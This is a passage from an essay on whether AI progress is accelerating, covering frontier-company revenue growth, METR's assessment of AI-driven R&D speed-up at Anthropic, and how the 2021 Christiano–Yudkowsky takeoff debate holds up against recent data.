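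Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. The apparent acceleration could reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

A growth curve for a whole field can bend upwards because a faster-growing part has come to dominate it. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Whether AI revenue as a whole has really accelerated depends, as Todd says, on whether Anthropic can keep growing at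 its old rate once it makes up most of the total.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now contribute to the effort. METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 11 weeks of work with access to some of the company's internal data. By Anthropic's version of the capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

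*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports two further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

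The apparent shape of the curve depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single step when Anthropic produced its Mythos model, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards, but that the internal models make this explanation untenable. An outside observer is like someone who knows only the first of the tall pyramids, except that the later data points already exist and only the company can see them.

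In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do. Even if the estimates were accurate, progress might only have doubled in speed. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45 per cent unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. Researchers told METR they mainly used AI as an assistant. People are still filling the gaps in its abilities, much as Ngo expected, and the work they do themselves limits the overall speed.

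METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. AI Impacts had argued that this kind of feedback is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could become fast enough to look like one. The feedback could also make capability rise steeply over time while the return on each unit of research effort stayed the same or fell.

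### What each side of the 2021 debate can claim

Christiano can point out that no jump has come close to ten years' worth of progress. Each leading model followed a slightly weaker one that people already paid for, and revenue has grown enormously without any single release going from worthless to transformative. The start of AI-assisted research also resembles his forecast that AI would first double the speed of research. And progress sped up mainly on the tasks developers were training for, as his rule about targets implies.

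His expectation that developers would aim at usefulness throughout held up less well. They had that aim, but for years they lacked a good way to train for it, and when they found one, the slope of the index more than doubled. Ngo's concern that researchers might overlook a powerful change for a while was therefore partly justified, though the delay didn't lead to a huge jump.

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a decisive technology might make no great difference on existing tasks and then improve much faster on less popular ones. The time horizons partly fit this description, since o1-preview's result was unremarkable and growth was faster afterwards. But the faster growth came on programming, one of the most popular tasks, and progress on WeirdML did not speed up. Reasoning models are therefore a poor candidate for his core of generality. These curves are still very weak evidence against his view,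 because he never predicted that a core would have arrived by now and he allowed for gradual growth until close to the end.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more sharply about what AI-assisted research will do next. Christiano expects each doubling of research speed to take months, which would leave time to notice it. Yudkowsky expects a threshold beyond which improvement compounds much faster than that. In simulated data, Epoch's researchers could reliably detect a twofold speed-up from capability scores within two or three months. That would be soon enough to observe Christiano's first few doublings, if companies disclose the scores of unreleased models.
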